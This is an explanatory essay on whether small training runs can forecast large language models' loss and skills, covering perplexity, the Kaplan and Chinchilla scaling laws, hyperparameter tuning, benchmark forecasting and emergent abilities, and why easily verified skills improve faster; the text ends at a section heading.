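# Can small experiments predict what larger AI models will be able to do, and why do easily measured skills improve fastest?

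## What is being predicted, and what is being measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then adapt it to answer questions, write code or carry out longer pieces of work. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers want to know beforehand how well it will work. They can forecast fairly well how accurately the finished model will predict text. They are much less able to forecast its skills, and according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, a trade-press report, they often discover what a model can do only once it exists.

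The second question is why some skills improve faster than others. In July 2025, models from two companies reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Progress on judging which research problems are worth a year of someone's time has been slower, or at least harder to see. One possible explanation is that competition answers are easier to mark than research judgement.

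### Loss, scores and useful work

People who argue about these questions often use "capability" for quantities that can change separately. For a model that writes software, loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of code in files it has not seen before. Its score is the share of problems it solves on a programming test. Its useful work is the software a company ships because of it, minus the hours engineers spend correcting its output. A lower loss usually goes with higher scores, and higher scores usually go with more useful work, but neither is guaranteed. For example, code can pass every test and still need an afternoon of rewriting before anyone else can maintain it.

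Loss has an exact definition. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.4, the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, and a probability of 0.01 a loss of about 4.6. The loss on a whole text is the average over its N tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of that average:

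L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^L

Chang's university lecture slides, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, show the formulas for loss and perplexity side by side. Lower is better for both. If a model always gives the right token a probability of 0.4, its loss is 0.92 and its perplexity is e^0.92, or 2.5, which is also 1 divided by 0.4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely options.

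The loss averages the logarithms of the probabilities rather than the probabilities themselves, so one confident mistake outweighs a good deal of confident success. Suppose a second model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 at one position and 0.1 at the next. Its average probability is 0.5, better than the first model's 0.4. But its loss is the average of 0.11 and 2.30, about 1.20, and its perplexity is 3.3, which is worse.

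Some writers call the loss "cross-entropy loss" and others call the same quantity "log-perplexity". *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's internal code, almost exactly the value in the worked example above. The company's recent models are below 0.8, a perplexity of about 2.2. The drop from 2.5 looks small, and people disagree about how much skill such a drop can bring.

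A loss figure means little unless we know how it was measured. The text has to be held out, meaning kept away from the model during training, since otherwise a low loss may reflect memorization. The loss also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because longer tokens leave the model fewer but harder guesses. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure called bits per byte, which adds up the surprise over the whole text (using base-2 logarithms) and divides by the number of bytes, so the result no longer depends on how the text was cut. It still depends on which text is used. Code is more predictable than conversation, for example, so two companies that test on different files can't compare their numbers directly.

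The loss cannot fall to zero, because some text is unpredictable to any reader. A telephone number in the middle of an email is one example, and ordinary prose contains many smaller ones. The lowest loss any model could reach is the entropy of the text, meaning its inherent randomness, and nobody knows that value for the data developers use. OpenAI expects that near this limit, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability.

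Pachocki argues for perplexity as the industry's shared yardstick but also concedes that it matches no task people care about. Ability can also improve a great deal while the loss stays the same, as it does with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the company's figures as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training.

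### How developers train a model

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a model's parameters as "numerical knobs" that set the strength of the connections between its units. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. At the start of training, their values are arbitrary and the model's predictions are useless. The training software shows the model a batch of text, computes the loss, works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower it, and moves every parameter slightly that way. It then repeats this with the next batch.

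Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Researchers may use "scale" to mean compute, the number of parameters or the amount of training data, according to the glossary in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023). The three usually grow together, but a developer can use the same compute to train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more.

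Hyperparameters are the settings people choose before training, while parameters are the values that training finds. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a research paper whose experiments required training models from scratch, lists its hyperparameters. The main phase of training used 500 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 tokens and batches of 4,194,304 tokens, which works out to roughly 119,000 adjustments of the parameters. The learning rate, which governs how far each adjustment moves the parameters, had a maximum of 0.0003. A rate that is too low wastes compute, while one that is too high can make the loss shoot upwards and may cause the run to fail. Developers experiment in large part because nobody can derive the best value from first principles.

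Pretraining is the first, general phase, when the model learns to predict text of every sort. It produces a base model that can continue a document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training is everything done afterwards to shape the base model for use. Developers may show it worked examples of instructions and good responses, or train it towards the answers that human raters prefer. The boundary between the two phases is partly a matter of naming. The workshop glossary points out that when there are three stages of training, calling the first two "pre-training" is a choice. *Alignment Pretraining* has a middle stage, "midtraining", which uses a tenth as many tokens as pretraining, in sequences eight times as long.

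Reinforcement learning (RL) is the form of post-training that matters most here. The model attempts a task and receives a reward, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. Where the task has a right answer, the reward can come from a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. In a common version described by van Duijn and colleagues, the model produces several answers to the same problem, a verifier gives each +1 or −1, and the software uses the differences among them to set the direction of the update. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes the two usual forms of verifier. A coding task may come with test cases, so that anyone can check a solution by running it, while a competition problem needs an answer key that the checker holds and the model does not see.

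A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The simplest score is accuracy, the percentage of questions the model gets right. Another, Pass@K, allows K attempts at each problem and counts it as solved if any attempt is correct. The same model can score very differently under different rules. If it solves a certain problem one time in five, its expected score on that problem is 20% with one attempt and about 89% with ten independent attempts. If the questions and answers are in the training text, the model may score well by recalling them, so some designers keep part of the test private.

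### What a small experiment is

A small experiment is a training run a fraction of the size of the one the developer cares about. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* show roughly what one costs. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and took about 20,000 hours of processor time, including post-training, which the paper estimates cost $35,000. At the processor speed it reports, that is roughly 3 × 10^22 operations, and the largest runs use more than three thousand times as many. These models weren't trained to prepare for a larger one, but a company preparing for a large run can afford a great many runs of this size.

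Developers use small runs for two purposes. One is to choose a recipe, meaning the network design, data mixture and hyperparameters. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of the field by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), reports that this practice is common and that it works by extrapolating the best settings from small sizes to large ones. The other purpose is to forecast a result. The developer fits a scaling law, a formula that gives the loss as a function of scale, and extends it to the size of the planned run. Wolfe writes in *Scaling Laws for LLMs* that such forecasts provide the confidence to keep investing.

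Suppose a company is choosing between two recipes for a training run of 10^26 operations. It trains each at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations, and all six runs together use about 2% of the compute of the big one. Choosing a recipe is easier than forecasting its loss, because the company only needs to know which recipe will do better at 10^26. The choice can still go wrong, though. Recipe A may have the lower loss at all three small sizes while recipe B improves faster with each tenfold increase and overtakes A before 10^26. A company that had compared them only at 10^22 would then have picked the wrong one.

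Prediction also depends on what the developer measures in the small runs. Even a poor model has a loss, and the loss changes a little with every improvement, so there is always a curve to extend. A score on a hard test may be zero at all three small sizes, in which case the developer can't tell whether a larger model will also score zero or score high.

### Measuring a skill and checking an answer

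Much of the argument over uneven progress depends on distinguishing "easy to measure" from "easy to check". A skill is easy to measure if some score rises when, and only when, the skill improves. A task is easy to check if someone can judge a single answer quickly, reliably and with few resources.

In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives examples of how much the effort of checking varies between tasks. A sudoku that takes a long time to solve can be checked in moments. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and someone can propose a new diet in one sentence that would take years of study to confirm. Preparation can make checking easier. Marking a competition problem is laborious from scratch but trivial with an answer key, and a thorough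 set of tests can check code in seconds, which is much faster than reading it for errors. How easy a task is to check therefore depends partly on how much of this preparation someone has already done.

Skills whose individual answers are easy to check are often easy to measure too, because averaging many right-or-wrong verdicts gives a score. Weather forecasting is easy to measure even though a single forecast is hard to check. One dry day after a forecast of a 70% chance of rain doesn't show whether the forecast was good, since a good forecaster will see a dry day three times in ten after saying 70%. But if it rained on about 700 of a thousand such days, the probabilities were sound.

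In software, by contrast, each answer is easy to check by running the program against its tests, but engineering skill is still hard to measure. The pass rate may be a poor measure because engineering skill includes deciding what to build and writing code that other people can change.

The distinction matters for training because RL needs a reward for each attempt, so it works most directly where single answers are easy to check. Without a good score for a skill, it can be hard to tell whether the skill is improving quickly or not at all.

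### Four positions

Some researchers hold that carefully designed small training runs can predict the results of large ones, because the loss falls regularly as scale increases. They attribute most surprises to poor experiments. Others agree that the loss is predictable but argue that it reveals little about what matters, because new skills cannot be predicted from it. They point to emergent abilities, which appear to be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

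The other two positions concern the order in which skills improve. Wei holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, so mathematics with answer keys and code with tests improve early and research judgement improves late. Others argue that hard-to-check skills are improving too, either because general ability carries over from one kind of task to another or because developers are finding ways to grade work that has no answer key. They also argue that part of the apparent lag only reflects a lack of good ways to score these skills.

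## The case that small training runs predict large ones

Researchers who trust small experiments point out that the loss curve keeps the same shape from tiny models to enormous ones. Small runs have sometimes given wrong answers, but these researchers mostly blame poorly tuned hyperparameters. They also argue that two models with the same training text and the same loss have much the same skills. If so, a recipe that reaches a given loss for less money is better, even if nobody can predict which skills that loss will bring.

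### A formula for the loss

The usual formula gives the loss in terms of the number of parameters, p, and the number of training tokens, d:

L(p, d) = e + a/p^i + b/d^k

The first term, e, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. The constants a and b set the size of these two terms, while the exponents i and k set how fast they shrink as parameters and text increase. If i is 0.3, for example, a model with ten times the parameters has half the extra loss from limited size. Developers estimate all five constants by training models of several sizes on several amounts of text and finding the values that best fit the losses. The formula describes the best loss achievable with p parameters and d tokens, so it assumes good hyperparameters.

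Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute is c = 6pd. A fixed budget forces a trade, because a model twice as large can read only half as much text. The best split is the point at which moving a little compute from one side to the other no longer lowers the loss. To find it, replace d with c/6p in the formula and set the derivative with respect to p to zero, which gives:

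i × a/p^i = k × b/d^k

At the best split the two penalties stay in a constant ratio, however large the budget. For them to shrink in step, p has to grow as c^(k/(i+k)) and d as c^(i/(i+k)). Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, put both back into the formula and get the loss above the floor as a single power of compute:

L − e ∝ c^(−ik/(i+k))

If i and k are both 0.3, the combined exponent is 0.09/0.6, or 0.15. That is close to the real value of about 0.154 given in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which includes a survey of published exponents.

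With an exponent of 0.15, using 1,000 times more compute cuts the reducible loss (the part above the floor) to 1,000^−0.15, or about 0.35, of its value. An exponent of 0.14 would give 0.38 and one of 0.16 would give 0.33. Suppose a small run has a loss of 1.0, of which 0.6 is the floor. The forecast for the large run is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35, or about 0.74, and the other two exponents give 0.75 and 0.73. A small error in the exponent therefore changes the forecast little, even with a thousandfold increase in compute. But loss falls slowly, since halving the reducible part takes about 100 times more compute.

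Some papers report a much smaller exponent, around 0.05. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* attributes the difference to the floor. Nearly every study that reports 0.05 fitted a power law to the whole loss and left the floor, e, out of the formula. In the example above, the whole loss falls from 1.0 to 0.74, and fitting that fall without a floor gives an exponent of about 0.04.

### Two studies that disagreed

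The best-known early laws came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that the loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's width and depth had little effect on the loss within a wide range. They concluded that, for a fixed amount of compute, developers should train very large models on fairly modest amounts of text and stop well before the loss levelled off. In one of their fits, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73. With 100 times the compute, that rule would make the model about 29 times larger but use only about 3.5 times as much text.

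Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Some experiments fixed the model's size and varied the amount of text, and others fixed the compute and varied the size. They found an exponent of 0.5, so parameters and text should grow at the same rate. With 100 times the compute, a model should have ten times as many parameters and train on ten times as much text.

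They then tested the claim by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but was trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher and several other larger models on a wide range of tests, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Kaplan's rule had led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Researchers still call the formula above the Chinchilla law.

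Later work traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, copied Kaplan's batch size, learning-rate schedule and way of counting parameters, and got an exponent close to the 0.88 from another of Kaplan's fits. The schedule raised the learning rate gradually over roughly the first 1.6 billion tokens. At Hoffmann's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than about 79 million parameters would finish training before this warm-up ended.

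Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's group left out the embeddings, the tables that connect tokens to the network's internal numbers. These tables can hold most of a small model's parameters. One such table makes up about 3.2 million of the 3.5 million parameters that Lourie and colleagues count in the smallest model they trained, and about a fifth of those in their largest.

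The episode shows that small runs can mislead an industry for two years. It also supports the defenders' diagnosis, since researchers found the causes and could reproduce the wrong answer by repeating the old choices. However, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructs the original data, disputes Hoffmann's confidence intervals.

### Carrying settings up to a large run

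A scaling law fitted to well-tuned small models can forecast a large run only if the large run is also well tuned, and tuning a large run by trial and error is too expensive. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) presents a method that rescales each layer's starting values and learning rate according to the layer's width, so that the best settings stay the same as the network grows. A developer can then search for good settings on a small copy and reuse them on the full-sized model. Other researchers let the best settings change with model size and fit a scaling law to that change.

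OpenAI used small training runs to forecast GPT-4's loss. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it could not tune so large a model extensively, so it built training methods that behave the same way at every scale. It then fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, the same kind of law with compute as the only variable and c as the floor, to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without looking at partial results, and it closely matched the final loss on internal code that the model had not seen. The forecast covered a large change, since with an exponent of 0.15 the reducible loss would fall to a quarter of its value over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute.

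OpenAI also used training runs with about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems (recounted in Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*). The average pass rate changed smoothly with scale even though success on individual problems sometimes went down as models grew.

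This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence for the position, but it comes from one run. OpenAI also published the forecast only after it knew the result, and outsiders cannot tell whether it made other forecasts that failed.

### Why small models hide the law

Many researchers have tried to find scaling laws in small models and failed. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed published scaling laws and found many hard to reproduce. They judged laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer to be unreliable. Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, argue that small models do follow scaling laws, and that earlier attempts failed to find them because researchers tuned the hyperparameters too little.

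They trained about 3,800 configurations of a standard language model on educational web text, at seven sizes from 4 million to 268 million parameters. For each configuration, they chose seven hyperparameters at random, including the batch size and a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1. They fitted the formula to the best losses at 4 to 34 million parameters, used the 67- and 134-million-parameter models to make decisions along the way, and kept the 268-million-parameter model for the final test.

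The law appeared only when the search tried enough configurations at each size. With 4 per size, the losses showed no pattern that the formula could fit, and with 16 the law was still too faint to estimate. With 64 the law was clear but its forecasts for larger models were poor, and with 256 it was accurate. All four fits were tested against the best losses from the entire search. The law from the full search typically missed the loss of the 268-million model by about 0.0045 bits per character, a measure similar to bits per byte.

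Chance explains much of this. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. Four random tries have about a 28% chance of including such a configuration, and sixteen have about a 73% chance. A researcher who tries four settings at each of four sizes will therefore usually fit a curve to a mixture of good and bad runs. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% of configurations were that good, so four tries have about a 73% chance of including one. Large models are easier to tune, which is also why settings from small models transfer to them with little adjustment.

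Lourie and colleagues describe the same change in terms of an "effective number of hyperparameters", γ, which is the number of independent directions in which changing the settings noticeably raises the loss near the best point. The expected gap between the best of M random runs and the true optimum shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ), so quadrupling the runs halves the gap when γ is 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth when γ is 1. In their experiments, γ fell towards 1 as models grew. More parameters clearly lowered it, while more text had much less effect.

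Other choices mattered less for finding the law, though some greatly affected its accuracy. Six different ways of counting parameters all produced a reasonable fit. Choosing the best settings separately for each combination of size and text halved the squared error on the test model. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the error by 98%. Lourie and colleagues call this a refinement because the law is recognisable without it, but a company that wanted a forecast would consider it necessary.

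The experiments are appealing in large part because they need little compute. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single processor. Even the 268-million-parameter model, trained on 32 tokens per parameter, used only about 10^19 operations, while the largest runs use several million times as many.

### How far the curve can be trusted

Two developers can agree on the results of every run they have made and still disagree about a much larger one. Suppose both have a loss of 1.0 from one run and 0.883 from another with ten times the compute. Both results fit a curve with a floor (the lowest loss any model could reach) of 0.6 and an exponent of 0.15, which the first developer uses, and a curve with a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.116, which the second uses. At 1,000 times the compute of the first run, they forecast losses of 0.74 and 0.72, a small difference. At a million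 times, they forecast 0.65 and 0.60, so the second developer expects a loss about as low as the first thinks is possible.

Lourie and colleagues saw this when they fitted the law to several independent samples of 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, because the samples gave very different values for the floor. Small models are far above the floor, so they provide little information about it. The group concludes that nobody should choose between two designs by extending both curves and picking the one that ends lower.

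Lourie and colleagues also work out which errors affect the forecast most. Suppose the floor is known, so that the fit is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and there are four sizes, each double the last. A 1% error in the loss at the largest size shifts the forecast by 1.6% for a model three doublings larger and by 3.7% for one ten doublings larger. The same error at the second-smallest size shifts the nearer forecast by only 0.2%. Careful tuning therefore matters most at the two ends of the range. Larger models cost more to train, so the best plan balances each size's influence on the forecast against its cost. They derive such a plan but have not yet tried it.

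A forecast can also be weakened if the small runs all use the same number of tokens per parameter. Suppose that number is 20 and the two exponents are equal. Then both penalties shrink together, and the formula becomes e + (a + b/20^k)/p^i. The runs determine only the sum in the brackets, so any number of pairs of a and b fit equally well, and the developer can't predict the loss at 100 tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests this. When fitted to runs with a single ratio, the Chinchilla formula accounted for 78% of the variation in runs with other ratios, on average, and Kaplan's formula accounted for 50%.

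The formula may also need replacing. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla law with a newer one. On one full collection of runs, the Chinchilla law's error on distant extrapolations was about three times its error inside the fitted range, and the newer formula was hardly better at that distance. When the fit used only a restricted subset of those runs, the Chinchilla law's distant error was about four times its error inside the range, and the newer formula cut that distant error to roughly a sixth.

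These results support a narrower claim than first seemed likely. A careful developer can expect a small set of runs to forecast the loss well for runs that use ten or a hundred times as much compute, and OpenAI's experience suggests that a well-prepared company can forecast it over a larger range. The results do not support extending a fit from models of a few million parameters straight to the frontier.

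### Why the same loss should mean the same skills

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not show which tasks the model could do. Defenders of small-scale prediction respond to this objection with a 2025 paper by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues. *LLMs on the Line* found that the pretraining data determines how a model's losses on different texts and tasks move together. Model size, hyperparameters, the tokenizer and even a quite different network design generally had little effect.

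Lourie and colleagues go further and treat the loss as a stand-in for all of a model's skills, provided the training data stays the same. For each skill, the training data determines a curve of ability against loss, and every model trained on that data falls on the curve at the point given by its loss. This holds even if the curve is bumpy and its shape isn't known in advance. A better design reaches each point on the curve with less compute. A researcher who only wants to improve the design can therefore compare losses and ignore the skills, including those whose scores rise irregularly.

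The argument fails if the data changes. If a developer replaces some of the web pages in the training text with programs, the loss on code will probably fall, the loss on web pages may rise, and the new model will lie on a different set of curves. Its loss will no longer show whether it is better or worse than the old model.

Krajewski and colleagues, for example, trained one group of models on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics, and another on C4, a collection of web text alone. The C4 models improved smoothly on eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning, but did no better than chance on code and mathematics. Anyone who judged them by their loss on web text would have missed this. Small experiments are therefore much less useful for choosing data than for choosing designs, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge.

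The evidence for the link is also weaker than the argument requires. Lourie and colleagues largely assume the link and check it on six multiple-choice tests, using models far smaller than any commercial one. The results for different designs fall close to a common curve, with some scatter. The link covers only pretraining, so it leaves out any skills that post-training adds.

### A design question answered with small runs

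Lourie and colleagues demonstrated the method on the question of where to put the normalization layers in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. The field had taken nearly three years to settle this question. Normalization layers keep the network's internal numbers within a steady range. The original design placed them after each processing step (post-norm). Later researchers moved them before each step (pre-norm), and the advantage was greatest in deep models, which are expensive to test.

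The group trained 128 configurations of each design at 134 million parameters. At 4 and 34 million, they trained 128 configurations of pre-norm and about 510 of post-norm, because post-norm was harder to tune. When training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so one billion-parameter run uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or about 65,000 at 4 million. The whole study used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

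Besides fitting two curves and comparing their ends, they checked whether the search had come close to the best settings. It had, though only a small fraction of post-norm configurations did well. They then checked whether tuning became easier with size. It became clearly easier for pre-norm but only slightly easier for post-norm, where many runs at larger sizes still got stuck at a worse loss. Models of both designs with the same loss had similar scores on the multiple-choice tests, so the loss was a fair basis for comparison.

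Pre-norm had the better loss over the sizes Lourie and colleagues tried. When they fitted each design with its own loss floor, the curves crossed at a size beyond the experiments, with post-norm ahead after that. With a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They chose pre-norm, as the field already had, because it was easier to tune and better where the curves were most reliable.

This is a reasonable way to decide, but the test would be more convincing on a question whose answer nobody knew. The fits alone did not settle the matter, and an experimenter who expected post-norm to win could have cited the version with separate floors.

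### Forecasting test scores

Other researchers have tried to forecast test scores directly. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a "ladder" of small models to forecast the scores of two larger ones. They trained each of four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on four different amounts of text, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The targets, from the open OLMo 2 family, were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The 16 small runs together used less than 1% of the compute of the two targets, and the 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times as much compute as the largest small run.

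They first measure the model's loss on the text of the correct answer to each multiple-choice question, which they call the task loss, and fit the Chinchilla formula to it. Then they fit an S-shaped curve that converts task loss into accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints (copies of the models saved at different points in training). The curve is S-shaped because a weak model guesses at random and a strong one approaches a perfect score.

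The forecasts for both targets came within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy on four of the eight tests, including MMLU. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The method did worst on two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, where it underestimated the larger target's accuracy by roughly a tenth and a sixth, respectively. Tests whose losses varied most between checkpoints also tended to have the worst forecasts, so developers have some warning of which forecasts to distrust.

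It helped that Bhagia and colleagues had the models rank the full text of each possible answer by its loss. The more usual format lists the answers and asks for a letter, and models show no ability to handle it until they have several billion parameters. With that format, a series of small models that stopped at 1.3 billion parameters would have shown no trend to extrapolate.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, skip the intermediate loss. In work for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they relate accuracy directly to compute with a law that has only two constants for each test:

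−ln Q = A/C^α

Here Q is the accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is the compute. Suppose a model scores 50% and α is 0.25. Ten times the compute raises the score to 68%, and 100 times raises it to 80%. A model with a hundredth of the compute scores 11%, and one with a ten-thousandth scores 0.1%. A developer who tested only the smallest model would see almost no ability, even though accuracy rises smoothly with compute under this law.

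They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. They tuned the learning rate on a small model and transferred the result with Yang's method. For the main forecasts they used 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations, and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 tests was 2.0 percentage points. It was 0.5 points for SciQ, which tests science questions, and 5.6 for GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. On LBPP, a programming test with low scores, an error of 1.5 points was 13% of the true value.

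In a direct comparison, the two-constant law missed by 1.5 points on average, while versions of the two-step method missed by more than 4. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first step growing in the second. Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite, with errors above 30 points when they predicted accuracy in one step from model size and amount of text. The studies differ in too many ways to say for certain why, but Krajewski's forecast was an easier test because it extended only over a factor of 6.7. Bhagia's targets lay much further from the small runs and were trained on far more text per parameter.

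Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because the others were too noisy. They found that its forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test. So a developer can't use the law to forecast a skill that none of the small models show yet. The law also covers only pretraining with a fixed data mixture.

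In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analyzed the scores of 77 existing public models, from 21 families, on eight standard tests. They found that three underlying quantities accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, close to an overall average of the scores, accounted for nearly 80% by itself. The second mostly reflected reasoning and the third programming. Within a family of models, the first quantity rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

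They then fitted S-shaped curves that predict other skills from these three quantities, using the 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a mid-sized open model. The remaining 30 served as the test. Four of the skills were ones that earlier researchers had described as appearing suddenly in large models. For the two arithmetic skills the group lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute, because too many of the 47 models could already do them almost perfectly. Typical errors, as the square root of the mean squared error, were much smaller than when they predicted the same scores from compute alone:

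| Task | Error from training compute | Error from the three quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 models released in the meantime, including Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open models of its day. The curves fit the new models well. Using only weaker models, the researchers forecast the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a set of multi-step tasks, to within about 1.5 points.

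The errors in the table are still large enough to matter. A forecast that misses by 10 points can't show whether a model will be dependable at multiplication. A larger problem is that Ruan's method needs a model's scores on standard tests before it can predict its other scores, so the model must already exist. To forecast a skill before training, a developer would first have to predict the three quantities from compute, within a single family of models, and that prediction would add its own error. Ruan and colleagues say the approach does not carry over directly to planning a pretraining run. It is better suited to estimating a finished model's score on an expensive test from its results on cheap ones.

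## The case that new skills cannot be read off the loss

Ruan's method needs a finished model, whereas a developer deciding whether to pay for a training run has only a forecast of the loss and the scores of much smaller models. Researchers who hold the second position accept the forecast but object that it leaves out what most people want to know. A model with a loss of 0.74 is better than one with a loss of 1.0, but nobody can tell from those two numbers whether the better model will find security holes in software or prove a theorem that mathematicians could not.

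### How a smooth loss can go with sudden skills

The loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most skills affect very few tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the last digit of a sum. A model that can't add gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, so its loss at that token is 2.30. A model that can add gives the right digit a probability close to 1, so its loss there is close to zero. Learning to add lowers the average loss by about 2.30/10,000, or 0.00023. On OpenAI's test data, the loss fell by about 0.23, a thousand times as much, between GPT-3.5 and the first model to produce striking results on open mathematics problems. The loss curve therefore wouldn't show when the model learned to add.

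A fall of 0.01 in the loss could come from slightly better guesses at every token or from the model learning about forty skills like addition at once. If models learn thousands of skills at different scales, the separate drops in the loss add up to a smooth curve, and a developer can extend that curve accurately without knowing which skill comes next.

This arithmetic shows only that skills could appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Evidence of whether they do has to come from the larger models that developers have built.

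### Skills that smaller models lacked

Ganguli and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They pointed out that developers could predict a large model's loss but not its specific skills. The predictable loss encourages companies to build larger models, while the unpredictable skills make it hard to foresee what will happen when companies release those models.

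In the same year Wei, who later proposed the link between training and verification, published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* with Tay and other colleagues. They collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better, and concluded that nobody could have predicted these skills by extrapolating from the small models. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion scored well above it.

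Another of their tasks was Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes, which took up to about 5 × 10^23 operations to train. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about five times as much training compute, did better than chance. A developer who had seen only the earlier results could reasonably have concluded that no amount of scaling would enable a model to do this task.

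A third example is three-digit addition. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, report scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. A straight line through the first two scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would give about 32% for the largest model.

But a straight line is a poor choice for a score that has to level off at 100%. Krajewski's law, −ln Q = A/C^α, has a more suitable shape. The three models are versions of GPT-3 trained on the same amount of text, so their compute is proportional to their size. Fitting the law to the two smaller models' scores of 1% and 8% forecasts about 70% for the largest, reasonably close to the real 80%. The forecast depends heavily on the smallest model's score. It would be 56% if that model's true score were 2%, and 81% if it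 were 0.5%. Krajewski's group also published the law years after GPT-3 came out, so nobody could have used it at the time.

Addition was therefore at least partly predictable once a model could do 8% of the sums. It is harder to argue that Word in Context was predictable, because the smaller models gave no signal that anyone could have fitted Krajewski's law to. There is a separate dispute about whether some of these jumps are artefacts of how the tests were scored.

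### The objection to the word "emergence"

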